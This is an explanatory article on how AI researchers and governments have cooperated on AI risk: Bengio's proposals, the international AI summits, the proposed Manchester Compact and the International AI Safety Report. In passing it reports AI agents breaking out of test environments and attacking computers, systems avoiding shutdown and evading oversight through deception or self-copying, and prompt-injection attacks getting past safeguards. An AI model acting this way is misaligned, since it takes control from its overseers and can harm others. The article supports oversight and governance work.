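# Dialogue and Collaboration Between Researchers and Governments on AI Risk: What It Has Looked Like in Practice

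## What did Bengio ask for, and why would researchers and governments need each other?

Since 2023, AI researchers and governments have tried working together on the dangers of advanced AI through summits, shared scientific reports, government institutes that test new models, and continuing talks between Chinese and Western scientists. Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these systems at a given time.

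Since 2023, Yoshua Bengio has pressed governments to work with scientists continuously and across borders. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risk with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

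### The risks at issue

Bengio's appeals to governments keep coming back to misuse, loss of control and concentration of power.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, written for a US Senate subcommittee, Bengio (2023) gave the example of a system that learns from molecular biology data to design medicines. The same system could design a biological or chemical weapon if a user asked for one. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests had not ruled out that a novice could use the models to make such a weapon.

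Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A capable system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown can become a step towards the goal even though nobody asked for it. In his testimony, Bengio traces the problem to the difficulty of stating goals, which he compares to writing a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so the other party can follow the wording and ignore the intention, and an AI system can do the same with its instructions. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged in the Safety Report that existing systems could not yet permanently escape human control, though they were getting better at working on their own.

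Concentration of power is the least familiar of these risks. A company or state whose AI systems were far ahead of everyone else's could use them to invent new weapons or take over whole markets, and nobody else would be strong enough to restrain it. Bengio (2024) warned in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* that this dominance could be economic, political or military, and could build up gradually.

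Bengio later gave this last risk more prominence. In his 2023 testimony, the main scenarios were deliberate harm, loss of control, and accidental harm from faulty tools, such as a lending algorithm biased against people of colour. He mentioned concentration of power mainly as something that badly designed licensing might worsen. Two years later, he named it first when he briefed the UN Security Council, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The change complicates his case for government involvement, because a state can abuse an AI advantage as well as prevent such abuse. The 2026 Safety Report, which has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, has no separate section on the subject.

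### What each side lacks

Governments have the authority to act on these risks, but Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that they see little of what happens inside the companies and are short of people who understand the technology. The group thought that almost no government's plans provided anything like enough money or talent for overseeing frontier AI, and doubted that governments could build the necessary expertise quickly. It included Andrew Yao and two colleagues from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group released the paper in October 2023, and *Science* published a version the following May.

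Bengio and his co-authors complained that recent policies only required companies to report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests, shortly before release. They wanted regulators to make developers admit outside auditors on site from the start of a model's development. The auditors would get "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings, and permission to fine-tune it, which means training it further to see what it can then do. The researchers asked for so much because an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that the ability is absent. A model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one, or after more training. An official who has a finished model for a few days and can only type questions into it will therefore learn rather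 little.

The problem remained in 2026. Bengio and colleagues note in the Safety Report that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

Researchers outside the companies, by contrast, know the technology but have no right to see a model before its release. They also cannot easily build their own, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the Safety Report's estimate. Money for safety work has also been scarce. In their 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues estimated that 1–3% of AI publications deal with safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

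Researchers also have no legal power to make a company stop training a model, even if they conclude that it should; only a state can do that. And they lack a mandate, because how much risk a society should accept is a political question, and knowing how neural networks work gives them no special standing to answer it. Bengio made a similar point in an interview for TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, arguing that protecting the public has to enter into decisions about AI, which "means governments, or even the international community, needs to have a say".

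The 2023 paper proposes a fairly exact division of work, based on what engineers call a safety case. In aviation and medical devices, a manufacturer has to show that its product keeps risk within acceptable limits, using a structured argument with evidence and claims that others could prove false. Bengio and colleagues wanted frontier AI developers to do the same. The company would write the argument, since it knows its own system best. The government would set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts and outside auditors to check the argument, run its own tests, and hold the company liable if the claims turned out to be false. Without the experts, the government would have to accept the company's word, and the experts need the government because otherwise they could review only what the company chose to show them.

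Many AI researchers, however, have ties to the industry. LeCun worked for Meta when he publicly disagreed with Bengio's warnings in 2023. According to the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper, one author, Jeff Clune, advised Google DeepMind, and another, Anca Dragan, took a job there after the group had written the manuscript. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author, told TIME that the group had wanted to offer thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". He added that governments had by then accepted that the risks were real and were asking researchers what to do about them. If governments want answers from people whom the companies do not pay, those people need another source of funding, which is one reason nearly all of Bengio's proposals involve public money.

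### The evidence dilemma

A government willing to act still has to decide when. AI systems change within months, while good evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive proof, serious damage may come first.

The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and does not say whether acting too early or too late is worse. Bengio himself told the Senate that governments must not wait for a crisis, and his 2023 paper with like-minded colleagues holds that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. His argument depends mostly on that judgement, which researchers who think the extreme scenarios far-fetched have no reason to share. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*,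 Bengio (2023) responded to his disagreement with LeCun by arguing that when experts differ this much, the uncertainty is itself a reason for more research. This is hard to fault as a case for research, but weaker as a case for licences and bans, which burden companies and users even if the danger never arrives.

One way to soften the dilemma is to write rules now that take effect later. In the 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI systems reach set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on such rules. But the policies depend on tests that detect when a system has reached a milestone, and Bengio and colleagues admit that current tests miss things. They therefore also ask for large safety margins, which in practice means stricter and earlier rules than the milestones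 alone would require.

Critics also made the practical objection that large companies can afford the paperwork of licensing and small ones cannot. When TIME put this to Bengio, he called it "completely false", saying the burden would fall only on companies building the largest and most capable models. Russell remarked that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants still open every year. Bengio's answer holds for small firms that build small models, but it is weaker for a young company that wants to compete at the frontier and would need a licence that its established rivals already had. Bengio recognised a version of this problem in his Senate testimony, where he suggested that a substantial fraction of licensed organisations should have a duty to spread the benefits, so that power would not collect in a few corporations.

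### The 2023 testimony

Bengio gave the Senate subcommittee three main proposals on 25 July 2023.

Bengio wanted national and multilateral regulation that went beyond voluntary guidelines and could change quickly. It would include mandatory standards, independent audits, and criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities. He wanted AI to face more scrutiny than the pharmaceutical, transport or nuclear industries. Countries would agree on minimum standards, domestic regulators would enforce them, and trade barriers would pressure countries that did not join. He also gave a longer list of measures, some of them drastic, which ranged from registering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to tying each social media account to a person who has shown identification face to face.

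He also asked for a large increase in research on AI safety and governance, with results open to everyone.

Bengio's last and most unusual proposal was for governments to invest immediately in countermeasures against "rogue AIs", systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not a human gave them those goals. Several highly secure laboratories in different countries would do this work under multilateral oversight. Non-profit and ideally non-governmental organizations would run the laboratories, to keep out national and commercial interests. He preferred a network to a single centre because independent laboratories would try different ideas, and because the network would keep working if one country ran into trouble.

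Bengio also wanted an international treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would set common rules on cybersecurity, safety restrictions and who may have access to powerful systems. As an example of how to begin, he pointed to the AI task force the British government had recently set up, which later became the UK AI Security Institute.

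A few days later, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) explained some of the politics to a US government advisory committee. He called talks with China the "immediate and primary action" because he thought other countries would find it easier to join once Washington and Beijing had agreed on principles. He described the secure laboratories as a project for a coalition of democracies, perhaps the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Governments would provide most of the money, and the laboratories would do classified research, share it only among themselves and work closely with national security agencies.

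These two ideas are hard to reconcile. Bengio meant the laboratories to lower the risk of an arms race, but the Chinese government could easily see a secret Western network for AI defence as part of one. He did not explain in the statement how a country could be the first partner in writing the rules but be left out of the research on enforcing safety.

### The 2026 speech, and what had hardened

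Bengio addressed the Security Council again on 23 September 2026. In the preceding months, AI agents, systems that act towards a goal over many steps with little human direction, had broken out of their test environments and attacked other computers. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he proposed three remedies. He called for science that is truly independent of the companies, with a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. He wanted a "real global dialogue" to replace decisions by a small group in a handful of countries. He also asked countries to work together on technical methods that make AI safe by design, backed by international agreements.

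Much of this was familiar from 2023. Bengio still wanted licences and independent checks, still compared AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and still held that no country could deal with the problem alone. But his argument that people could lose control of AI had changed. In the Senate testimony he had relied largely on hypothetical questions, such as whether a superhuman AI with internet access could copy itself to other machines to avoid shutdown. In 2026 he could point to actual events that, by his account, many independent experts had confirmed.

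He also demanded more of developers. In the testimony he had asked companies to document their safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards. In the speech he said they must demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train. A regulator who took this literally would have to judge a model before it exists, based on plans and experience with earlier models, and would need far more technical staff than for a check before release. On liability, he went from mentioning it as one incentive among others to calling for compulsory insurance.

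Bengio's tone towards the companies changed most. In 2023 he wrote that AI's promise had "rightfully attracted significant industrial investments" and that safety had received too little by comparison. In 2026 he accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate." He also told the Council that "the race is not a law of nature," rejecting the companies' explanation that competition leaves them no choice.

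In this speech, Bengio asked for joint work on AI that is safe from the start and did not repeat his call for secure laboratories. At the Council a year earlier, he had described LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build such systems. He had also called for verification technology, meaning software and hardware that would let countries check that others are keeping an agreement even if they do not trust one another. He told the same 2025 meeting that scientists did not yet know how to build AI that reliably follows instructions and does no harm. The technical remedy therefore depends on research whose outcome is uncertain, but governments could set up a shared system for reporting incidents fairly soon.

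Bengio had not given up the idea of an agency on the nuclear model, though he did not repeat the call for one in the speech. A week before the speech, he told the news agency AFP that the world needed guardrails like those for nuclear arms (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). Three weeks after the speech, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies' AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

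Governments were divided over how much of this they wanted. In the same week, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement in favour of stronger oversight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported. The American refusal matters especially because the companies with the most capable models are American. Individual countries can fund independent science and require incident reports by national law, but an agreement on how anyone may build frontier AI would mean little without the United States.

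### The forms cooperation can take

Bengio's proposals would require quite different kinds of cooperation between researchers and governments. Some kinds, such as advising a minister who is free to ignore the advice, require little of either side. Testing and rule-writing require much more, including secrets from companies and a share of the state's authority.

| Form | What researchers contribute | What governments contribute |
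|---|---|---|
| Advising | Testimony, briefings, warnings | A hearing, and the decision afterwards |
| Synthesising evidence | A joint account of what is known, uncertain and disputed | The commission, nominated experts, staff |
| Testing | Methods and people for evaluating models | Access to models, secure facilities, salaries |
| Funding | Research proposals and results | Money, computing power, priorities |
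| Drafting rules | Technical content, such as what a safety test must include | Legal force and enforcement |
| Diplomacy | Contacts and a common technical language across borders | Authority to make binding agreements |

These forms overlap. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute tests models and also provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Diplomacy can also begin in unofficial, or "Track II", dialogues, where experts from different countries talk without formally representing their states.

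## What have the international AI summits since 2023 achieved?

Three months after Bengio's Senate testimony, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. None of the summit declarations is legally binding, but the first two summits led to a shared scientific report, plans for governments to test new models, and detailed promises from companies. The last two drew far more countries and people but produced no comparable commitments on severe risks.

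### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. They included government leaders, ministers, company executives, academics and members of civil society groups, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute had held discussions with a wider group beforehand. The first day's sessions covered AI risks. On the second day, government leaders met developers and civil society representatives to discuss how to address them.

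Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day, and some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. The signatories wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Both the United States and China signed, which was a step towards what Bengio wanted, as he had told a US advisory committee that summer that talks with China should come first.

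The signatories promised rather little, however. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". They said that frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans, but set no specific standard for them to meet.

On the second day, the countries backed an independent "State of the Science" report, separately from the declaration, which included no request for one. The British government had commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group. The report became the International AI Safety Report, now in its second full edition.

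Some of the countries and companies also agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do this testing, and companies at the summit promised to cooperate. But by late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had made this promise had not yet given the institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

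Several participants wanted to go much further. They suggested that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, that officials should test models early in training, and that voluntary promises would eventually need to be made legally binding. These proposals were close to what Bengio was asking for. The participants agreed to discuss these ideas again in Korea and France.

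### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met on the second with people from companies, universities and civil society. Bengio's group published an interim version of its report in time for the meeting.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration that listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, so the agenda had already begun to widen beyond safety. In an annex, they stated their ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety, in which government institutes could share tests and information about models. Both texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

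Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, which is more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley text. They named two dangerous AI abilities: helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to define thresholds at which such risks would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. China took part in the ministers' discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

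The most concrete result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them on the first day, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

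Each company undertook to publish a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. This is a developer's plan for measuring severe risks and for what it will do when a model reaches set danger levels. Under the terms, which are available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to:

- assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
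- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models come;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
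- give named roles and enough resources to this work;
- report publicly on how they are carrying it out, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and share further details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

The promise to stop in extreme cases resembles the idea from Bletchley that a model should have to pass a safety check before release. Under the Seoul commitments, though, each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments.

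Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The British government collected these comments for its press release, so they were likely to be favourable. Garfinkel still had a good point, because outsiders can complain when a company ignores a threshold it has published, which is difficult if the company has only said that it takes safety seriously.

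The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### Paris, February 2025

The AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025, focused mostly on adopting AI and investing in it. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Emmanuel Macron spoke of AI as a force for progress, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

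Researchers who worked on severe risks mainly met elsewhere in the city. Around 100 side events took place over about ten days, some of them on loss of control, and Bengio appeared at many. His group had published the first full edition of its report about a week earlier. CSIS found that many of the companies that signed in Seoul had met their commitments by then, but none presented its safety framework at the summit, and they showed new products instead.

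Fifty-eight states, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's list (2025). Their priorities were access to AI for poorer countries, open and trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, jobs, the environment and international coordination. The founding members of a new "public interest" AI platform and incubator would support shared data, models and computing power. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and wanted a network of observatories on its effects on work.

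The signatories gave safety one short paragraph, in which they praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not include the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then, or the Bletchley suggestions about proving a model safe and testing it during training.

The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the declaration. A British spokesperson said it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government agreed with much of the rest of the declaration and signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

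The American government gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette reported. Vice President JD Vance hinted at some in a speech to the summit, where he put growth ahead of safety and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The Americans also reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. They therefore thought the text went too far, which was nearly the opposite of the British objection.

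Many observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. The statement does leave out national security, however, and a government can object to an omission. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, offered the generous interpretation that Britain might be defending the legacy of Bletchley. Others suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to the United States. Downing Street denied this, although the trade body UKAI welcomed the decision partly because it would help British firms keep working with American partners.

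### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was much larger than the previous summits. Its organisers billed it as the first global AI summit in the global south, and hundreds of thousands of people attended, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The "Impact" in its name referred to spreading the benefits of AI around the world.

At first, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) puts the later count at 91. This time the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed it. The declaration covers seven broad themes, including wider access to AI, secure and trusted systems, economic growth and science. Its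 supporters made no concrete commitments, though they backed several voluntary initiatives, such as one for pooling research capacity across countries.

Investors made more specific commitments. India's IT minister said the country secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges during the event, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

Researchers had a visible place on the official programme. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026) records Bengio discussing the Safety Report with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, the head of the UK AI Security Institute, Adam Beaumont, and the American social scientist Alondra Nelson. Asked what had changed most in a year, Bengio pointed to agents that work for hours or days with login credentials, internet access and less human supervision. He said this months before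 the break-outs he described to the Security Council in September.

The panel also discussed why such warnings are hard to turn into law. Teo argued that badly targeted rules slow innovation and can also make citizens believe they are safe when they are not. Bengio and Nelson thought something was missing between the scientific evidence and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists could fill part of this gap by setting out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing between them.

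### Was the wider agenda a mistake?

| Summit | Main text | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
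| New Delhi, 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who wanted broader summits had good reasons. The leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration mostly represented rich Western countries, but everyone will have to live with AI. Teo compared Singapore's position to its role in aviation. The country builds no aircraft, but millions of people pass through its airport, so it has to care how others build and maintain planes. At another session in New Delhi, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras complained that nearly all accounts of AI's social effects came from the West and that nobody knew enough about what was happening in India (Digital Watch, *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026)). International rules that ignore this gap could easily fail to cover harms in countries that researchers seldom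 study.

The wider agenda also overlaps with one of Bengio's concerns, the concentration of power. Many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle-sized powers stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), though delegates usually discussed this as a development issue.

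Critics complained mainly that leaders were spending less of their time together on the dangers of AI, even though AI systems had become much more capable since Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials were so disappointed that they told CSIS they might ask for an end to the summits and concentrate instead on existing international bodies.

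By the time of the Paris summit, the United States had a new administration that was hostile to AI regulation, and the French hosts wanted investment. Those changes probably explain more of the retreat from safety than the longer guest list does. CSIS thought that the number of participants in Paris made agreement much harder, but Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the Bletchley Declaration with its language about catastrophic harm, so a large meeting does not necessarily rule out a serious text. The critics therefore have a stronger case against what governments dropped than against what they added.

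### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain now wants leaders to deal with severe risks again, this time in the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), describes a "Manchester Compact" with four principles, which the government calls guardrails:

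- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Bengio and his colleagues had proposed a very similar role, on-site auditors, in 2023.

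Government researchers contributed directly to the announcement. The day before, the AI Security Institute (renamed from the AI Safety Institute shortly after the Paris summit) had sent Burnham a letter about companies using AI to build their next models. Its staff believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with setting up the institute and called it "a global asset". The institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain.

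Burnham said he had also consulted AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried about how fast things were moving. That may make an agreement easier, but Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him and later published the transcript, was less confident, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The second and third principles would mean little if companies could decide what evaluators may publish.

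The G20 itself may be a harder problem. In September 2026, under the American presidency, its members adopted a different agreement, which presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth (G20 Research Group, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, 2026). All of them, including China and Russia, supported the American preference for existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). This does not strictly contradict Burnham's principles, because governments could have existing bodies do the checking. But President Trump rejects global AI rules, as Stan noted in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) when Burnham raised the idea at the UN that month. The Greek news site Enikos, in a summary of Politico's reporting, also listed China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles (*«Συμμαχία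 των Προθύμων» για το AI*, 2026).

Burnham did not say in the announcement whether the Compact would be binding. His government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Slow G20 talks could therefore delay British legislation.

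## How is the International AI Safety Report written, and what does it give governments?

The countries at Bletchley Park wanted a shared account of the science of AI risk, and Bengio's group has provided one since May 2024 in the International AI Safety Report. In this evidence synthesis, experts weigh existing research and state what is known, uncertain and disputed. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and how developers and governments can manage them.

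Most governments employ few people who can follow technical research on AI, so the report's main benefit to them is that others have read that research for them. The first full edition is nearly 300 pages long (*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, 2025). Ministers can instead read the executive summary, which the British government also published in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish (UK government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The experts whom governments nominate to advise on the report are also supposed to promote its findings at home.

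### From commission to final text

The British government commissioned the report and chose Bengio as chair. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat together with Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio and colleagues describe the rest of the process in the front matter of the 2026 edition:

1. A team of more than 30 people writes the drafts, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the heads of individual chapters.
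2. Outside specialists review early drafts in their own subjects.
3. The team sends a combined draft to the experts whom governments and international organisations nominated, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups.
4. The writers and Bengio go through the comments and make the changes they consider appropriate.

Nobody outside the writing team can force a change to the report. The rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave Bengio the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. The secretariat helped recruit the writers, collected the nominees' comments and coordinated the edits that followed. The writing team for the 2026 edition, led by Bengio, had "full discretion" over its content.

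The nominees form the Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists academics such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, officials such as the chief scientific adviser of Britain's technology department, and a few people from business, including Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. No nominee can be an expert on everything from bioweapons to labour markets. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe of the state funding agency Research Ireland, described himself as a conduit to the country's AI experts.

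The 2024 rules required the panel to meet at least twice for each report, and told the chair and secretariat to seek consensus. If they found none, the chair decided, and members who still disagreed could have their views printed. One member, Seoighe, had his printed in the interim report. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative", and that readers might conclude the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which would make the report less useful to policymakers. He also thought it was a significant omission not to cover human rights assessments in more depth. No other panel member appears in the section on differing views in Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*.

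Bengio excluded companies from that first version to avoid conflicts of interest. He then asked them for evidence, because they had driven most of the recent advances and also researched the risks. By 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The companies' comments probably matter less than their data. In the reference list, the writers put an asterisk next to works published by an AI company and preprints with at least half their authors at one. Some important figures depend on such sources. For example, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers given ten attempts got past a model's safeguards about half the time using prompt injection, meaning inputs designed to make the model misbehave. The developers had supplied the success rates.

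### What the climate panel does differently

Bengio modelled the project partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), he wrote on his website in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The IPCC has reviewed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. In both projects, scientists write the text and governments comment on it. Government delegates then go through the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line and must all agree on the wording, whereas no government approves any part of the AI report.

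A government cannot easily dismiss a summary as the opinion of a few scientists if its own delegates approved it line by line. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that the IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years, each closely tied to high-level international climate policy.

At that pace, an assessment of AI would describe systems no longer in use. The approval process can also weaken the findings. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants at a workshop on AI risk modelling argued that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and that its reports had historically understated the pace of climate change. They expected similar pressure on any such body for AI, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their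 systems.

Bengio's group produced its interim report in six months, and no country could delay or soften it. But governments have not committed to anything in it, and every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. A minister who dislikes a finding can ignore it without going back on anything the country agreed to.

Some researchers want governments more closely involved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises a proposal by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis for several complementary reports by different groups of contributors. Pouget and Dennis thought that policymakers should take part in the United Nations' version, as they do in the IPCC. This division makes sense if the UN's panel can win broad agreement while Bengio's group works faster. For research that changes within months, speed seems more valuable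 than formal approval. The United States and China could easily spend so long negotiating a sentence about loss of control that it would be out of date by the time they agreed.

### The editions so far

| Edition | Date | Experts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | General-purpose AI, its risks and technical ways to reduce them |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | The same, with more on open-weight models, which anyone can download |
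| First update | 15 October 2025 | A smaller team | New abilities and what they mean for the risks |
| Second update | 25 November 2025 | A smaller team | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | More than 100 | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |

Even without government approval, the writers have struggled to keep up with advances in AI. They finished the first full report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, which was much better than earlier models at programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note acknowledging that o3 had passed a reasoning test that he and many other experts had recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the group wrote its risk assessments.

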